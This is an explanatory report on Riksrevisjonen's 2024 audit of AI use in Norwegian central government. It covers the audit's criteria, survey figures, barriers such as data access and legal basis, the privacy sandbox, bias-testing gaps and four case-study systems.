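# The Norwegian audit office's 2024 report on AI in central government and the ministry's response

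## What was audited, and how

On 2 September 2024 Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, submitted to parliament a report on artificial intelligence (AI) in central government. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (Document 3:18 (2023–2024)) covers 2018 to 2023. Overall, the office concluded that the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, which coordinates digital policy across government, had done too little to help the public sector exploit AI and adopt it responsibly. It judged the combined effort too weak given Norway's stated ambition of a "world-class" AI infrastructure.

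The main document is also available in English, as the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The appendices, which give the full account of methods and findings, are available only in Norwegian. Below, "agency" means any body the audit covered, including wholly state-owned companies and health trusts (the state bodies that run hospitals).

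### The audit office and its scale of criticism

The audit office examines the government on behalf of the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. According to the Storting's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens årsrapport for 2023*, a committee recommendation on the office's annual report, the office audits ministries, other state bodies and the state's interests in companies, starting from the Storting's decisions, such as laws and resolutions.

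Part of the audit office's work is checking accounts. A performance audit instead examines whether the government has carried out what parliament wanted, and how well. Parliament's wishes are often loosely worded, so the auditors first have to assemble criteria from white papers, committee remarks, budget documents and statutes, and then compare the government's conduct with them. The office can criticise and recommend, but it cannot instruct a ministry. Under the practice set out in Riksrevisjonen's *Dokument 3:1 (2024–2025)*, it normally follows up a performance audit three years after parliament has dealt with it, and keeps the case open if the necessary changes have not been made.

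The office grades its criticism on three levels. "Highly objectionable" is for serious weaknesses that can have major consequences for individuals or society. "Objectionable" is for significant weaknesses whose consequences may often be moderate to major. "Unsatisfactory", the mildest level, is for weaknesses that have such direct consequences to a lesser degree. The office gave the ministry's work on AI this mildest grade. The grade depends largely on harm, so work with many shortcomings can still receive a mild one.

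### Who answers for AI in the Norwegian state

Under Norway's sector principle, each ministry is responsible for its own policy area, including the use of technology in it. The Ministry of Health and Care Services is responsible for AI in hospitals, and the Ministry of Finance for AI in the tax administration. Responsibility for the relevant laws is also divided. The Ministry of Justice and Public Security is responsible for the acts on public administration and personal data, and the Ministry of Culture and Equality for those on discrimination and archives.

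In addition, one ministry has a coordinating role and must identify problems that cut across sectors, and initiate, coordinate and follow up measures against them. The government also expects it to push digitalisation forward. It works mainly through the Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), a directorate that carries out digital policy and advises other agencies, and the Data Protection Authority, which independently supervises compliance with privacy law. Each year the ministry sends the rest of the state a circular of current requirements and recommendations on digitalisation.

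The Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development held the coordinating role until the end of 2023. The Prime Minister's Office announced a new ministry in October 2023, and on 1 January 2024 the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance took over, with Karianne Tung as minister. The ministry named in the verdict therefore did not exist in any of the years under review. The auditors mostly used the new name, even for what its predecessor had done or failed to do. When presenting *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024) to the press, Riksrevisjonen acknowledged that it had gathered most of its data before the split. The criticism is best read as aimed at whichever ministry held the coordinating role at the time.

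### What parliament and the government had asked for

The Storting had been asking for more AI for some years. In the 2016–2017 session, a majority of its transport and communications committee wrote that automation and AI had enormous potential to raise productivity, above all in the public sector. In the 2020–2021 session, the committee on local government and public administration considered a white paper on innovation in the public sector. The committee was very concerned that the government should work towards a world-class infrastructure for AI, which is the phrase that matters most for the verdict. This infrastructure included regulations that suit digitalisation, good language resources, fast and robust communication networks, and enough computing power. The committee also wanted AI to be controlled, to protect privacy and avoid worsening differences in power and income.

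This criterion has an obvious weakness, because the committee listed four ingredients without setting a threshold for any of them, and "world-class" is a comparison with other countries that the auditors did not set out to make. They could still examine whether anyone had made a coordinated effort toward that standard.

The other main source of criteria was the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which the government of the day published in January 2020. Later budget proposals to the Storting described it as setting the course for Norway's AI efforts. Many of its 51 measures are modest and practical. A later status list in the Storting's papers includes a Norwegian version of the online course "Elements of AI", support for flexible further education, and a plan for digital skills in the public sector. In the strategy, the government urged agencies to actively explore the potential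 of AI on the basis of "responsible and trustworthy AI". It also adopted seven requirements from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, under which AI systems should respect human autonomy and control, be safe and technically robust, protect privacy, be transparent, provide for inclusion and equal treatment, benefit society and the environment, and have mechanisms for accountability.

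The audit office used this to form its own working concept of responsible use. The concept covers developing, buying and using AI systems in ways that respect privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and technical safety and robustness, and managing each system to secure these throughout its life.

The auditors agreed that the state ought to use more AI. They pointed to an ageing population, a growing need for health workers and shrinking oil revenues. They also cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon Economics that full use of existing AI could increase efficiency in public-sector tasks that take up the equivalent of 155,000 full-time jobs a year. In October 2025, the National Audit Office of Norway expanded the report's footnote on this estimate to explain that Menon had used the language model GPT-4 to estimate how much AI could be used in different kinds of jobs, then multiplied the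 result by employment figures. Menon itself had warned that such estimates would be imprecise. The report's criticism of the ministry does not depend on the estimate, though the estimate contributes to the report's sense of urgency.

In spring 2024, after the auditors had finished collecting data, Tung set a far more specific target, that 80 per cent of the public sector should use AI by 2025. The target was public by mid-April, when *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (Digi.no, 2024) relayed a story from the broadcaster NRK. Lisa Reutter, a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, said in the story that the target was so unrealistic she almost had to laugh. Reutter thought the government should identify the problems before prescribing the solution, and that funding, skills and political aims were lacking.

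Tung defended the figure during oral questions on 8 May, according to the minutes (Storting, 2024). She called it realistic and said that AI was a means to a better and renewed public sector. Her examples were hospitals, casework, and the city of Trondheim, which had used AI to help set property tax. Anne Kristine Linnestad of the Conservative Party praised the ambition but asked how anyone would measure the effects. Tung replied that she was not after as many measurements as possible, and referred to international comparisons by the OECD and the EU. She also mentioned a recent report in which only two in ten employees had received training or information about AI.

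Nobody in that exchange explained what the 80 per cent was a percentage of. Krogstie, in *Anvendelse av kunstig intelligens (KI) i Norge*, took it to mean the share of public bodies that had adopted AI, which is the natural reading. But the public sector includes the municipalities, and the audit covered only the state. The audit office mentioned the goal as background and left it out of the criteria. When it told the press in September that the state had a long way to go, it was comparing a target for the whole public sector with a measurement of the state alone.

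The auditors asked three questions:

1. Do agencies use AI to improve services and make them more efficient?
2. Do they take ethical principles into account when they develop and use it?
3. Does the ministry's coordination make responsible use easier?

### What counted as AI

The audit office took its definition of AI from the 2020 strategy. Under this definition, an AI system works towards a set goal by interpreting data, whether structured or not, and acting on the result. The auditors broke this down into three requirements, that a system take in data, interpret them in light of a task, and produce a decision, recommendation or other action that fits the task. Interpretation is the core requirement, and the office distinguished four ways of doing it.

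- **Rule-based robots** follow explicit instructions of the form "if x = a, then do Y". They usually imitate what a clerk does at a screen, and typical uses are bookkeeping and invoice handling.
- **Expert systems** draw on a knowledge base that captures the experience and rules of thumb of human specialists. Some chatbots work this way.
- **Statistical models** start from a theory or assumptions about the world and use data to predict an outcome, for example through logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes or a no.
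- **Machine learning** dispenses with the prior theory. The system derives its rules from historical data and applies them to new cases, such as recognising objects in images or finding anomalies in large data sets. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is a branch of it.

People in the field sometimes call the first three "simple" AI and machine learning "advanced" AI. Machine learning is often harder to explain, because it may be impossible to say why a particular case got a particular result.

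This definition is broad, and the audit office noted that it includes simple algorithms that fall outside the definition in the EU's AI Act. For example, a small program might read the supplier number and amount on an incoming invoice, compare them with an order, and approve payment if they match. It would count as AI in the audit because it takes in data, interprets them by a fixed rule and acts, provided that the agency had developed it or had it adapted to its own needs.

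The auditors left out off-the-shelf AI, meaning bought products that an agency uses without adaptation. If every caseworker in an office drafted letters in ordinary ChatGPT, that use did not count, even though ChatGPT uses very advanced machine learning. Tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot counted only if the agency had developed them further, adapted them or built them into a system of its own. This exclusion made some sense, because much of the audit concerned how agencies develop and test their systems, and an agency that uses a finished product on the kind of data it was made for has no model of its own to validate. The auditors did include bought systems that process sensitive personal data.

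Counting invoice robots makes the state look more advanced than it was, and the office conceded that a stricter definition would have given a much lower number of systems. Leaving out ChatGPT, by contrast, makes AI look rarer in daily work than it was, increasingly so from the end of 2022, when such tools became easy to get. The audit has no figures on off-the-shelf use that could correct for this. Its counts are best understood as covering systems that agencies had built, adapted or had to test for themselves.

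The audit did not cover the defence sector, the ministries themselves, the county governors, the Storting, the Sámi Parliament, or state funds such as the large pension fund that invests abroad. It also excluded any use of AI that falls under the Security Act, which protects national security interests, because the legal basis and the risks are different there. The auditors left out pure research, an exclusion that matters for universities and hospitals, but included research projects whose result was meant for regular operation.

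### The evidence and the road to publication

The auditors collected their data from February 2023 to March 2024. They began by sending five questions to just over 200 agencies, because earlier surveys had relied on volunteers and so gave an incomplete picture. They then sent a detailed questionnaire to people with professional responsibility for particular AI systems. They chose four systems as case studies: one that the tax administration uses to select tax deductions for checking, one that helps the Labour Inspection Authority choose which businesses to inspect, one that the Public Service Pension Fund uses to re-check payments, and one that classifies cells for diagnosis at St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim. The auditors also interviewed ministries, agencies and the equality ombud, and read budget instructions, annual reports and the ministry's own spreadsheet on the progress of the 51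 measures.

The letter and the questionnaire give a broad view, but they rely on what agencies reported about themselves. The case studies are more detailed and draw on internal documents and conversations with the project teams, but the auditors did not review the program code. The auditors could therefore judge whether an agency had routines and a documented process for responsible use, but not whether a system broke any of the principles in practice.

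The last stage took a little over four months:

- **24 April 2024:** The audit office sent the draft report to six ministries. They answered between 22 and 27 May, and the auditors worked most of the comments into the text.
- **21 June:** The office sent the draft of the main document, with its conclusions and recommendations, to Tung, and asked how the ministry would follow up and whether it disagreed.
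- **7 August:** Tung replied, two days before the deadline.
- **20 August:** The board of the audit office adopted the document, with no further remarks on the reply.
- **2 September:** The office submitted it to the Storting and presented it to the press.

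## How much AI agencies used, and what held them back

In spring 2023 the auditors wrote to 214 agencies under 14 ministries and asked about their use of AI. Of these, 194 replied (91 per cent): 33 health trusts, 34 wholly state-owned companies and 127 other state bodies. Riksrevisjonen credited an agency with AI experience if it answered yes to at least one of three questions:

- Had it adopted AI, or did it have a project under way to do so?
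- Had it used AI in a one-off project since 2018?
- Had it, since 2018, stopped a process in which it had considered, developed or used AI?

Eighty-five agencies, or 44 per cent, passed the test. An agency that had looked into AI and dropped the idea would also have passed, so the share with a working system was probably well below 44 per cent. Health trusts had the highest pass rate, at 73 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the companies and 36 per cent for the other state bodies.

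Few of the agencies without AI experience planned to adopt it. The audit office put the share at just under 20 per cent in its main document and told the press it was one in five. The full report mentions only 15 agencies that were considering AI, which is 14 per cent of the 109 without experience.

The auditors then sent a questionnaire to 143 people whom the agencies had named as professionally responsible for their AI systems, and 112 (78 per cent) answered. The auditors excluded eight replies, for example because the respondent did not feel competent to answer or did not work with AI as the audit defined it. That left 104 people in 66 agencies. Of these agencies, 56 per cent had one to three systems, and about 30 per cent had just one. Only seven agencies had ten or more.

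### What the agencies had built

From the letters the auditors also counted AI systems under each ministry, from 2018 to spring 2023:

| Ministry | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Health and Care Services | 111 |
| Education and Research | 81 |
| Finance | 66 |
| Trade, Industry and Fisheries | 49 |
| Climate and Environment | 26 |
| Justice and Public Security | 22 |
| Transport | 19 |
| Culture and Equality | 18 |
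| Labour and Social Inclusion | 18 |
| Agriculture and Food | 15 |
| Petroleum and Energy | 15 |
| Local Government and Regional Development | 6 |
| Children and Families | 1 |
| Foreign Affairs | 0 |

Four ministries accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the systems, but some ministries have more agencies than others. The average per agency was highest under the Ministry of Finance, followed by Climate and Environment and then Health and Care Services. The audit office attributed some of the differences to the sectors' needs and starting points. Hospitals, for instance, have established research groups and large health registers on which to train models. The audit office thought that steering from the ministries might also matter.

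The numbers in the table add up to 447, but the people who answered the questionnaire could speak for only about 300 systems. This is partly because the letters also covered finished and abandoned projects, while the questionnaire covered only systems in use or under development, and partly because some contact people never answered. The highest answer on the form was also "more than 10", which the auditors entered as 11. The tax administration had experience with more than 30 systems, but if one person had answered for all of them, they would have been counted as 11.

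The auditors have detailed information on only 189 of the 300 systems, because they asked each respondent to describe three at most. They asked respondents with more than three to pick the most advanced, the most expensive and the one that could have the greatest consequences for individuals. The 189 are therefore more advanced than the 300 as a whole. Machine learning accounted for 51 per cent of the 189 and 44 per cent of the 300.

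The other 56 per cent of the 300 used only fixed rules or simple models, and 26 of the 66 agencies had nothing more advanced. Six agencies had only rule-based systems, which most definitions would not count as AI. One respondent pointed out that the agency's project would not qualify under the definition in *Store norske leksikon*, the Norwegian encyclopedia, but the auditors asked for answers anyway. Agencies with many systems did not necessarily have advanced ones. Of the seven with ten or more, four relied mainly on rule-based systems, and only two had a substantial share of advanced models.

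Health trusts used machine learning the most, in 58 per cent of their systems, against 41 per cent in other state bodies and 27 per cent in the companies. Vestre Viken was the first trust in Norway to adopt a system that checks images for broken bones, which it does in a minute. Akershus University Hospital had developed a model to get more out of its heart measurements (ECGs). However, among the 189 systems, 63 per cent of those in the health trusts were still under development, while almost 70 per cent of those in the companies were in use.

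Even a large agency that invested early could be slow to put its own AI into use. The Labour and Welfare Administration (Nav) manages about a third of the state budget and set up an AI unit in 2017. When the auditors interviewed Nav in November 2023, it had not yet deployed any AI developed in-house.

### Purposes, costs and results

Most agencies wanted AI to help them do their existing work better. Respondents could give several purposes for each system, and they named three purposes for roughly 55 to 60 per cent of systems each: better information for decisions, freeing up time, and improving core tasks or creating new services. Nearly half of the systems were meant to speed up casework or the handling of enquiries. Fewer than 10 per cent were meant to reduce staffing, and this was the main purpose for only 1 per cent. Over half of the systems were partly automated and just under 30 per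 cent fully automated.

The projects were small. Respondents estimated that more than a third had cost less than NOK 1 million before the system came into use. About 70 per cent had involved five employees or fewer, and only 12 per cent had taken more than two years. These estimates are rough, and some may leave out expensive servers and cloud services. There is no national figure to compare them with. The ministry told the auditors that it had approached Statistics Norway in 2021 about measuring investment in AI, but never got a concrete answer.

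Respondents thought that about 75 per cent of the 101 systems in use had achieved the intended improvement, and that another 15 per cent had partly achieved it. For the rest, they did not know or thought it was too early to tell.

This is weak evidence of success, because respondents were judging systems they were responsible for. The question also went only to people with systems still in use, so projects that had failed and closed could not lower the score. Systems that a supplier had helped develop got lower ratings. Respondents said that about 55 per cent of these had met expectations and nearly 25 per cent had partly met them.

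The case studies contain a few firmer results. In 2021, inspections of deductions selected by the tax administration's model changed tax by NOK 309 million. At the Public Service Pension Fund, each survivor's pension used to require two caseworkers because the rules are complicated. An AI system now does the second calculation, and one caseworker makes the decision. These are real gains, but each comes from a single task in an agency with unusually strong expertise. The audit office acknowledged that there were few cases in which AI had made the public sector much more productive.

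### What stood in the way

The percentages on barriers come from the 104 questionnaire respondents, who all worked in agencies that had already started with AI, so they do little to explain why other agencies had not. The letters also drew comments from agencies without AI. The problems that stood out in the letters included a lack of expertise and uncertainty about the legal basis for using personal data.

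About half of the respondents had struggled with poor access to data or poor data quality. They described delays, higher costs and worse solutions, and several projects had stopped. Agencies need data both to train their own models and to test the ones they buy. The finished systems that hospitals buy have often been trained on patients in other countries, so hospitals have to check whether they are as accurate on Norwegian patients as the supplier promises. Hospitals told the auditors that their patient record systems exchanged data poorly with the other systems in which doctors enter information, and that some data were not digital. The government dropped a planned national platform for analysing health data in a public cloud after the EU Court of Justice's Schrems II judgment changed the legal conditions.

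Getting data from other agencies could be just as difficult. Nav said that figures from Statistics Norway were not detailed enough for its needs. It also had to wait for the municipalities' annual reports to find out what social assistance they had given to its users. Agencies are required to register descriptions of their data sets in a National Data Catalogue so that others can find them. At the end of 2022 the catalogue listed 1,658 data sets, only 83 more than a year earlier. Only 64 state agencies, about a quarter of those required to register data sets, had registered any. The ministry said it was not aware of major difficulties in getting access to other agencies' data for AI.

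Just under half of the respondents said their digital infrastructure or IT solutions did not suit AI. The share was about 55 per cent among those who worked with advanced machine learning and 41 per cent among the others. This difference makes sense because a simple bookkeeping robot needs much less storage and computing power than a model that learns from images. Only 13 per cent of the systems used a cloud-based platform for AI or machine learning. About a quarter of the respondents also named funding as a problem.

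The Pension Fund argued that many public bodies had no platform for analysing data, and that the state could help the smaller ones by running such platforms centrally. The National Security Authority had recommended a national cloud service because it considered dependence on foreign providers a vulnerability for some kinds of data. But people disagreed about how to set it up, partly because several agencies had already invested in commercial clouds. Public bodies could already apply for time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that Norway helps to fund through an EU partnership. Norway's own supercomputing service, Sigma2, mainly served researchers, and the ministry wanted to open it more to other sectors.

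**Competence.** Slightly under half of the respondents depended on consultants or suppliers to develop AI, which mostly led to higher costs and delays. The problem was partly a shortage of specialists. The number of planned places in higher IT education rose from 1,480 in 2011 to over 2,700 in 2023. But the auditors cited forecasts that between 55,000 and 75,000 workers with that education would be needed in 2030, up from about 40,000 in 2020. The Pension Fund hired only people with doctorates in subjects such as physics and statistics for its analysis group, which not every small agency could do.

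Between 35 and 40 per cent of the respondents had faced weak internal support, unrealistic expectations from users or managers, or resistance to changing how people worked. *Kompetansebehov i staten* (2025), a review of skills needs by DFØ, the state's directorate for public administration and financial management, shows that many agencies still reported challenges with using AI.

**Language.** Public bodies must by law use, develop and strengthen Sámi languages and the two written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, including when they communicate through AI. But a handful of global companies have developed nearly all the large language models behind tools such as ChatGPT, and they do not necessarily take Norwegian language and society into account. The National Library offers large collections of Norwegian text and speech for training models, but it reported that dialect material was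 limited and that the data needed to adapt language models for use as chatbots were almost entirely missing. Copyright also restricts what developers can use, so the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the library to study how much protected works improve Norwegian models and whether to compensate the rights holders.

The audit gives no percentage for the language barrier, and the evidence for it comes largely from that ministry and the library. The barrier probably mattered less for the systems in the survey than for the generative tools that agencies were starting to adopt, since only about a third of the surveyed systems analysed text and fewer than 5 per cent analysed speech.

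### How large is the unused potential?

The audit office concluded that the public sector had a large unused potential to become more efficient through digitalisation and AI. This conclusion rests partly on Menon's estimate that AI could do work equal to 155,000 full-time jobs, which depends heavily on GPT-4's rough estimates of the share of work AI could do in each occupation. In an invented example, a share of 20 per cent in an occupation with 50,000 employees would add 10,000 full-time jobs to the total. If the correct share were 10 per cent, the occupation would add only 5,000.

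The calculation, as the audit office describes it, also leaves out the cost of building systems, checking their output and reorganising the work. Saved hours do not automatically lead to savings. Ten minutes saved for each of 50 employees adds up to a full working day, but the agency can only use that time if it changes who does what.

On 29 October 2025, more than a year after publication, the National Audit Office of Norway expanded its footnote on the estimate. It did not explain the change or revise its conclusion.

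The international studies cited in the report are also mostly about what AI could do. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, estimated that AI could automate more than 80 per cent of complex repetitive tasks in British public administration. The consultancy McKinsey put the automation potential in customer-oriented services at 60 per cent over five to ten years. The auditors added a warning from the OECD that studies of actual productivity gains often cover a small number of early adopters, and that lasting effects depend on wide use and good integration into how organisations work. The tax and pension examples make it likely that agencies could gain more from AI than they did, but they don't support a figure anywhere near 155,000.

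### Later surveys and the 80 per cent goal

Later surveys give much higher figures for AI use, but they mostly measure generative AI, including the off-the-shelf tools that the audit left out. The best known is the state employer survey, which the government sends twice a year to the heads of human resources (HR) in just under 200 state bodies. In autumn 2023, the government asked them whether they knew of any generative AI that had come into use outside HR that year. In Regjeringen's *Arbeidsgiverbarometer 2023-2* (2024), 33.9 per cent of respondents said yes, 52.7 per cent said no and 13.4 per cent did not know. In bodies with at least 1,000 full-time positions, 55 per cent said yes, compared with 8 per cent in those with fewer than 50.

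By spring 2025 the share of agencies reporting AI use was 70 per cent, according to a ministry press release relayed in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*. The ministry called this a doubling in a year and a half. Use had surely grown a great deal, but part of the rise may come from the way the survey works. HR managers were reporting what they knew about other departments, and they were more likely to know about AI use as AI became a bigger topic. The survey question also came to cover a longer period. In summer 2024, DFD's *Statens arbeidsgiverbarometer 2024-1* (2024) covered use begun in "2023 or 2024", so an agency that had tried a tool in 2023 and given it up could still answer yes. In that survey, 122 of 196 managers replied (62 per cent), and those interested in AI may have been keener to do so. A yes could also mean anything from one team translating texts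 to a whole agency using AI every day.

The audit's 44 per cent is not comparable with the employer survey's figures. It covers AI that agencies had built or adapted over more than five years, and the auditors collected the data before most agencies had got far with ChatGPT. The audit would count an agency with a single invoice robot, which the employer survey would not, but would leave out one whose staff all wrote letters in ordinary ChatGPT, which the survey would include. Ministries and county governors take part in the survey but were outside the audit, and the survey has no category for health trusts, the heaviest users in the audit.

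Even a single round of the survey can produce different headline figures, depending on which question is cited. At a government seminar in March 2024, Norvoll (2024), in *Regjeringens arbeid med kunstig intelligens*, presented the autumn 2023 results as a quarter of the state using AI. That matches the 26 per cent who reported using it within HR rather than the 34 per cent who reported using it for other work. A later press release, relayed in Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*, put use within HR at 41 per cent, up from 19 per cent the year before. That 19 per cent is lower than the 26 per cent from autumn 2023, so these figures do not form a steady series either.

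In a separate survey, *IT i praksis*, the consultancy Ramboll (2026) found that 55 per cent of the public bodies surveyed had adopted AI in 2025 and nearly 70 per cent in 2026. The 2025 figure is 15 percentage points below the employer survey's figure for that year, again because the two surveys asked different respondents different questions.

By these measures, the public sector missed Tung's target of 80 per cent by 2025. Ramboll's figures are the better test because the target was not only for the state, and they were still below 80 per cent the year after the deadline. The employer survey was also 10 points short in spring 2025, though it covers only the state and doesn't show what happened later that year. The government's new goal, according to the lawyers' union Juristforbundet (2026), is for all state agencies to have adopted AI by 2030. This goal is stricter because it applies to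 every state agency, but it no longer includes municipalities, and an agency could still meet it with a single chatbot.

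## Whether agencies used AI lawfully and responsibly

About 40 per cent of respondents to the National Audit Office of Norway's questionnaire said it was hard to safeguard privacy when developing AI. Many had struggled to find out whether privacy law allowed them to use personal data in a particular system, and this delayed several projects and raised their costs. Outside the health sector, 32 per cent of the systems respondents described used personal data, and 7 per cent used especially sensitive kinds, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

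### Legal basis for using personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is part of Norwegian law, requires anyone who collects, stores or analyses information about identifiable people to have a legal basis for doing so. Consent is one basis, but a public body usually relies on a statute that gives it a task and lets it use the data the task requires. An agency with a legal basis must still check that it uses no more data than necessary and that any new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

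AI makes this harder because an agency may use personal data at two stages. Developers first train the model on many people's records, and the agency then applies it to someone new. A statute may cover only the second stage.

The Public Service Pension Fund has a clear basis for both. When the GDPR became Norwegian law in 2018, the fund asked its ministry for the provisions it needed. The act governing the fund now allows it to use personal data it has collected "to develop and test IT systems". The tax administration has a similar provision. Both agencies told Riksrevisjonen that these provisions had helped their AI projects succeed.

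The welfare agency Nav is under the same ministry as the Pension Fund but did not have the same legal clarity. Nav normally has to call people on long-term sick leave to a meeting with their employer by week 26, and it wanted a model to predict who would need one. In January 2022 the Data Protection Authority concluded that Nav could lawfully use such a model, but was uncertain whether Nav could use personal data to develop it. The authority advised that Nav would need a clear statutory basis to continue developing the model, and Nav did not continue.

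The question was still open in May 2024. The Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion feared that a special provision would duplicate existing rules, and said Nav had to clarify what it needed. Nav wanted more support from the ministry. It also said its existing legal basis was sufficient for its AI work at the time, because each project kept to a single purpose. The auditors did not find that Nav was breaking the law. Their word "unresolved" therefore means that Nav did not know how much the law allowed it to do.

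Nav's position has not become much clearer since then. Nav states on its website that it uses personal data to develop and improve its systems, and it cites general statutes such as the National Insurance Act as its basis for processing the data. But the Data Protection Authority had warned in the 2022 case that such statutes are seldom written with machine learning in mind. Nav concluded in an undated presentation that AI requires legislation in new areas.

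The government has meanwhile proposed a provision much like the Pension Fund's for another agency, an approach that solves the problem one agency at a time. Its bill *Endringar i bustøttelova (handsaming av personopplysningar og automatiserte avgjerder)*, from the 2025–2026 session, would let the state housing bank use personal data to test, run and develop IT systems, but only if anonymous or fictitious data would not be enough. A committee majority in the Storting agreed that the bank needed a clear and up-to-date legal basis.

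The finance and health ministries had worked on clear statutes, and their sectors had many of the AI projects. The audit office warned that this does not prove a direct connection between clear statutes and greater use of AI, and Nav differs from the Pension Fund in other ways, including the large amount of sensitive data Nav holds.

Even with a clear legal basis, agencies have much legal work to do. If a project poses a high risk to people's rights, the agency must assess the consequences for privacy before processing the data. The Pension Fund wanted to find out whether AI could improve privacy in its work on personal injury insurance, but the assessment took two years and the fund never went further with the project. The tax administration said its internal legal clarifications could also take a very long time. Both it and Nav wanted a more unified approach across government to interpreting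 the rules. In 2024 the tax research centre Skatteforsk held workshops on these problems with the two agencies, the Data Protection Authority and others, and concluded that the legal framework for using public data still needed clarifying.

### The regulatory sandbox

Nav had received its answer in the Data Protection Authority's regulatory sandbox, which gives selected projects free guidance on privacy law. The authority opened the sandbox in November 2020, following a measure in that year's AI strategy. It was meant to help participants get from testing to a working system faster and to produce solutions that would serve as examples for others.

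By March 2024 the sandbox had received 83 applications, 28 of them from the public sector, and admitted 13 projects. Only five central government projects had taken part, from Nav, Akershus University Hospital, the Bergen health trust, the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate and the Police University College. Applications fell from 46 in 2021 to 11 in 2022, then rose to 26 in 2023. The Data Protection Authority wanted more applicants, but it lacked the resources to advertise the scheme beyond its own website and the capacity to guide more projects.

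The auditors interviewed two participants, Nav and Akershus University Hospital, and their experiences were very different. According to the audit office, one project's experience was less positive because it got no answer to its question. In the fuller account of Nav's project, however, Nav had concentrated on whether it could use the model, and the authority answered that it could. The legal basis for developing the model received little discussion during the project, although this was the issue that stopped it.

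Akershus University Hospital took part in spring 2022 with its model for analysing heart measurements, and was pleased with what it learned. It wanted to make sure that the model's predictions were fair to different groups of patients. Norwegian discrimination law covers characteristics such as ethnicity and gender identity, but the health service has data only on age and sex at birth, so the hospital could not on its own compare results for every protected group. The equality ombud later drew on the project in a guide to preventing discrimination in AI.

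An external evaluation in 2023 found the sandbox useful but recommended attracting more applicants and sharing the lessons more widely. The audit office largely agreed, and saw little sign that the projects had become examples for others or sped up deployment. With only two interviews, the auditors had little evidence of what participants gained. The small number of projects is a stronger reason to doubt that the sandbox could meet the needs of the whole state. From 2024 the authority also accepted digital projects that don't involve AI, and the sandbox was still one of its priorities in 2025, according to the digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet).

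### Written rules and what agencies tested

The questionnaire also covered the written guidelines that agencies used when developing AI. The auditors combined the answers into 82 organisational units, because large agencies can have several groups working separately. Over 60 per cent of units had guidelines on data processing. Among units with at least one system that used personal data, 64 per cent had guidelines on privacy by design (building privacy into a system from the start), but only 42 per cent had them on testing the results for bias. Fewer than half of all units had guidelines on introducing, monitoring and maintaining AI systems.

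A missing guideline is not always a failing, since some respondents had only simple internal systems and others discussed the issues within the project team. But the answers about what units did in practice followed a similar pattern to those about guidelines. About 60 per cent of the units confirmed statements about robustness, for example that they continually tested their systems for stability. Only 25 to 30 per cent said they made information about their use of AI, or about how a system reached its results, openly available to the people affected.

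The auditors asked about bias testing only for systems that could substantially affect individuals, for example their finances, health or legal position. These made up 16 per cent of the 189 systems, or about 30. Respondents said they had tested 13 per cent of these for bias, or about four systems. They had not tested 58 per cent, and did not know about the rest. Some said they lacked sufficient data, or were not allowed to use the personal data a test would require. Others said they were at an early stage, or checked and corrected the results afterwards.

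The auditors asked agencies that used advanced machine learning and reported having written guidelines for risk assessment to send in those guidelines. Seventeen did, and the four case-study agencies brought the total to 21. All the agencies that sent documents relied on general systems for assessing risk, and about half had or were developing an overall policy on responsible AI. Templates for risk analysis dealt mainly with ordinary IT security. Few agencies covered discrimination or the difficulty of explaining complex models, and none covered the risk that a model could leak personal data from its training material.

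Riksrevisjonen considered the immediate danger limited because many of the advanced systems were still under development, came already trained from a supplier or were for internal use only. However, all 17 agencies had said they had written guidelines, so the rest of central government was probably no further along.

### The four case studies

The auditors scored the systems in the questionnaire by risk to choose which ones to study more closely. A system got a higher score if, for example, it used personal data, had a complex algorithm, made automated decisions or affected people. They gave most weight to systems that mattered to society and were already in use. They also wanted a mix of sectors and risk levels, and one system that had been bought. They held meetings about eight candidates and dropped four, some because the model was almost too simple to call AI and others because the agency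 had not needed to adapt a supplier's product.

| Agency | What the system does | Personal data | What people do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax administration | Predicts which tax deductions are likely to be wrong | Yes | A caseworker decides whether to inspect |
| Labour Inspection Authority | Estimates the likelihood of serious violations at a business, in four levels | No | Inspectors see it with other information and choose whom to inspect |
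| Public Service Pension Fund | Estimates survivors' pensions | Yes | A caseworker compares the estimate with their own calculation |
| St. Olavs hospital | Sorts cells by whether they have a genetic mutation, as part of cancer diagnosis | Yes | Laboratory staff and a pathologist check it |

The first three agencies had built their own systems, while St. Olavs had bought a microscope with built-in AI. The full report describes all four projects as low-risk, but that description fits the microscope poorly. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, an English version of the audit's method, notes that the microscope counts as high-risk under the proposed EU AI Act because doctors use it in diagnosis.

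The auditors took their questions from two frameworks. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Norway wrote the first, for machine learning, in 2020. The second, which the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote in 2021, also covers simpler algorithms. The questions fell under five headings: governance, privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and robustness and security.

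The auditors rated each answer low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) and averaged the ratings under each heading. A project with one low, one medium and two high ratings under privacy, for example, would score 0.625 there. The main limit of the case studies is that the auditors did not read program code or run technical tests, so the scores reflect documented work and not how the systems behaved. A system's score on equal treatment therefore does not establish whether it treats everyone fairly.

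The three systems built by agencies scored high on governance, privacy, and robustness and security. All three had clear purposes and the usual security measures, such as access control, logging and backups. The two that used personal data had a legal basis for doing so and limited the data they used. The auditors did not score the microscope in the same way because its supplier and the body that certified it had much of the responsibility, but they found a broadly similar pattern.

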